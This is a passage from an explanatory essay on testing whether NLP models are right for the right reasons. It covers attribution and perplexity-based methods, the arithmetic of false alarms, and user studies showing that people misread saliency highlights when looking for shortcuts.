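On SCAT+, OpusMT Large did not need the context for about 30% of the pronouns it translated correctly. For ambiguous words, this share was about three quarters. Sarti and colleagues found that these answers fit the models' defaults, such as the masculine pronoun or a word's most common meaning. They therefore focused on the cases that did need context when evaluating PECoRe, which traces translated words to the context.

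Attribution scores alone would not have revealed these defaults. If a model writes "il" because it usually writes "il", an attribution method still ranks one of the context words first. If that word happens to be the noun the pronoun refers to, the prediction looks well founded and step 2 does not flag it.

The counts also leave some individual cases unclear. A model that would have written "il" without the context may still have used it, and a model that needed the context may have used the wrong part, such as a different masculine noun. A better check would be to replace the noun with one of the other gender. In the SCAT dialogue about a report in the infirmary, one could change "report" to "letter", which is feminine in French, and make the same change in the preceding French text. The model should then switch from "il" to "elle" if it uses the noun, but keep "il" if it relies on the masculine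 default.

### Measuring surprise instead of attribution

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, slides for a February 2026 talk, Cinà warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to believe explanations that confirm what one already thinks. If an image classifier recognises a meerkat and the explanation highlights the animal's head, people readily conclude that the model knows what a head is, although the highlighted pixels do not prove this.

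*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the slides, therefore does not use attribution scores. The benchmarks define which words should matter, and the researchers measure whether a model's surprise falls on those words, without human judgements of individual predictions.

They measure surprise by perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. They put both sentences of a minimal pair into a prompt. For example, one prompt states that "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" is ambiguous and that the version with "who had a green chair" is its unambiguous counterpart. A second prompt swaps the two sentences, which makes the statement false. The model is right if the true prompt has the lower overall perplexity. If it is right for the expected reason, the difference should come mainly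 from the pivotal tokens, the words that distinguish the two sentences.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in the perplexity of token $i$ between the two prompts, and let $P$ be the set of pivotal tokens. Prins and colleagues compute

$$\text{plain proportion} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} |\Delta_i|}{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}$$

and a normalised proportion, which keeps the direction of the effect. It is the average share of a pivotal token minus the median share of all tokens:

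$$\text{normalised proportion} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|} \;-\; \operatorname{median}_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}$$

Prins and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Mistral, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5) on five tasks. Two came from BLiMP, and the others covered ambiguity, stereotypes and, as a check of the method, lists of nonsense words containing one real word. On every task, pivotal tokens had more influence than other tokens. But accuracy did not correlate with the plain proportion, and models could be highly accurate without concentrating their surprise on the pivotal tokens. In the stereotype task, even the full stops accounted for part of the difference. They conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the expected ones.

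Prins and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that pivotal tokens explain at most about 50% of the difference on the BLiMP and stereotype tasks, as measured by the normalised proportion. This finding is weaker than it looks because, apart from the small adjustment for the median, 50% is the highest score a model could get. Their examples for these tasks have two pivotal words, such as "herself" and "himself", whose shares would average 0.5 if they accounted for the entire difference. In the nonsense task, where the real word is the pivotal token, the theoretical maximum is 1, but the score still peaked at around 0.6. They suggest that the real word also changes the probabilities of the nonsense words around it.

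The plain proportion can reach 1 regardless of how many pivotal words there are, but rare words can distort it. If the probability of a pivotal word falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its perplexity rises by 90. If the probability of an unusual name falls from 0.001 to 0.0009, its perplexity rises by 111, even though the model's prediction has barely changed. Using the logarithm of perplexity would avoid this, but Prins and colleagues kept the raw values to preserve large spikes at the pivotal words.

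The method also shows where perplexity is high, but not which earlier words caused it. High perplexity at "himself" in "Katherine can't help himself" suggests that the model detected a mismatch, but not necessarily with "Katherine". A model that always gave "herself" a higher probability after "can't help" would have equally high perplexity there. To test whether "Katherine" matters, a researcher would still have to change it to a man's name.

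### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if few predictions rest on wrong reasons. Suppose a model makes 1,000 correct predictions, and 100 of them are wrongly based. A test flags 80% of these and 15% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly based | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rightly based | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

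Only 80 of the 215 flags are right, or 37%. In general, if $b$ is the share of wrongly based predictions, $s$ the share of these that the test flags and $f$ the share of the others that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

If 30% of the predictions rested on wrong reasons, 70% of the flags would be right, but that share would fall to 5% if only 1% of the predictions did. A developer who trusted the flags in the second case would spend nearly all their time on sound predictions.

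A false alarm rate of 15% is realistic. LRP, one of the best methods in Poerner and colleagues' agreement test, missed the subject in 9% to 14% of correct predictions. Some of those misses may have come from real faults in the networks rather than from LRP, but weaker methods missed the subject far more often.

The changes in steps 3 and 4 are therefore essential. Suppose they confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms. About 72 real cases and 7 false alarms would remain, so 91% of the confirmed cases would be real. This calculation assumes that errors in the two stages are independent, but a word that is legitimate evidence and missing from the ground truth could cause errors in both.

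The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how often the model is right for the wrong reasons. In the example, the test flags 21.5% of the predictions, more than twice the true share. If $q$ is the share of predictions flagged, and the developer knows $s$ and $f$, the true share is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.215 - 0.15}{0.80 - 0.15} = 0.10$$

A developer could estimate $s$ and $f$ on a copy of the model with a planted shortcut, although natural shortcuts may be harder to detect. The 20 unflagged predictions that rest on wrong reasons never reach steps 3 and 4, so it is also worth applying these steps to a random sample of unflagged predictions.

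### Whether people notice shortcuts in attributions

Developers often skip the evidence tokens and look at highlighted inputs for anything odd. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this reveals a shortcut the user does not know about. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

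Four gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it, but they did poorly on the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was not good evidence of a fault. If the images a developer inspected had no tag, the highlights did not clearly show that the model had learned to use one.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Besides SmoothGrad, the participants saw explanations from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user, or from influence functions, which identify the training images that affected a prediction most. A control group saw only predictions.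 The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the median for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may still release the model. Knowing about possible shortcuts did not make SmoothGrad more useful.

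*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation methods detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. But even when a method's explanations for sound and faulty models differ measurably, a person may not notice the difference.

Text may be easier than images in that words are separate units with obvious meanings. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested readers on models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Here, it leads people to assume that a model reasons as they do.

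One model was an accurate version of BERT. The researchers trained another to follow a senseless rule, answering every question with the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. Crowd workers had to predict a model's answer and saw the real answer after each attempt. In a second experiment, other workers saw the highlights for two models side by side and had to pick the better model.

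| Highlights | Predicted the rule-following model | Predicted the accurate model | Picked the accurate model over the rule-following one | Picked the accurate model over a mediocre one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 45% | – | – |
| Plain gradient | 69% | 79% | 89% | 85% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 84% | 95% | 52% |

Without highlights, workers did not discover the simple rule even though they saw the model's answers. They chose the correct answer three times as often as the model's. Highlights helped a great deal, which is the strongest evidence here that attributions can correct a false belief about a model.

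However, the highlighted words in this task often include the answer itself, so workers could have predicted the model's answer without understanding the rule. The rule-following model also answered only about 15% of the questions correctly, so its faults were obvious from its answers. A model that is usually right for the wrong reasons would be much harder to spot.

The comparison with the mediocre model is closer to that situation, because both models behaved more or less sensibly. With integrated gradients, workers did no better than chance, and in half of their comments they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may still have been the more faithful method. If so, the highlights accurately showed the model's odd reasons, but they confused the workers instead of alerting them.

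People also misread the highlights themselves. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences with randomly coloured words. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, so only the colour should have affected their ratings. Colour had the largest effect, but workers also gave higher ratings to longer words (up to about eight letters) and to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Word length also had an effect in a German study and in one that used real scores from integrated gradients.

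A token's meaning affects how readers judge its highlight, which is a particular problem for finding shortcuts. One worker saw a full stop highlighted in red but rated it only 3 out of 7, because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Shortcuts are often tokens like this, so if readers discount whatever seems unimportant to them, they will overlook the highlights that should worry them most.

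How important a word seems also depends on the words next to it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with 100 crowd workers and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly highlighted word on the left could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they did not. With real scores from SHAP, these effects depended on the word to the right instead, so no simple correction works for every method. A weakly highlighted shortcut next to a strongly highlighted evidence token could therefore seem even less important than its score indicates.

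Schuff and colleagues found that showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. But readers could still dismiss a full stop because it seems irrelevant, so it is safer to have a program select the suspicious predictions from the scores and to test each one by changing the text.
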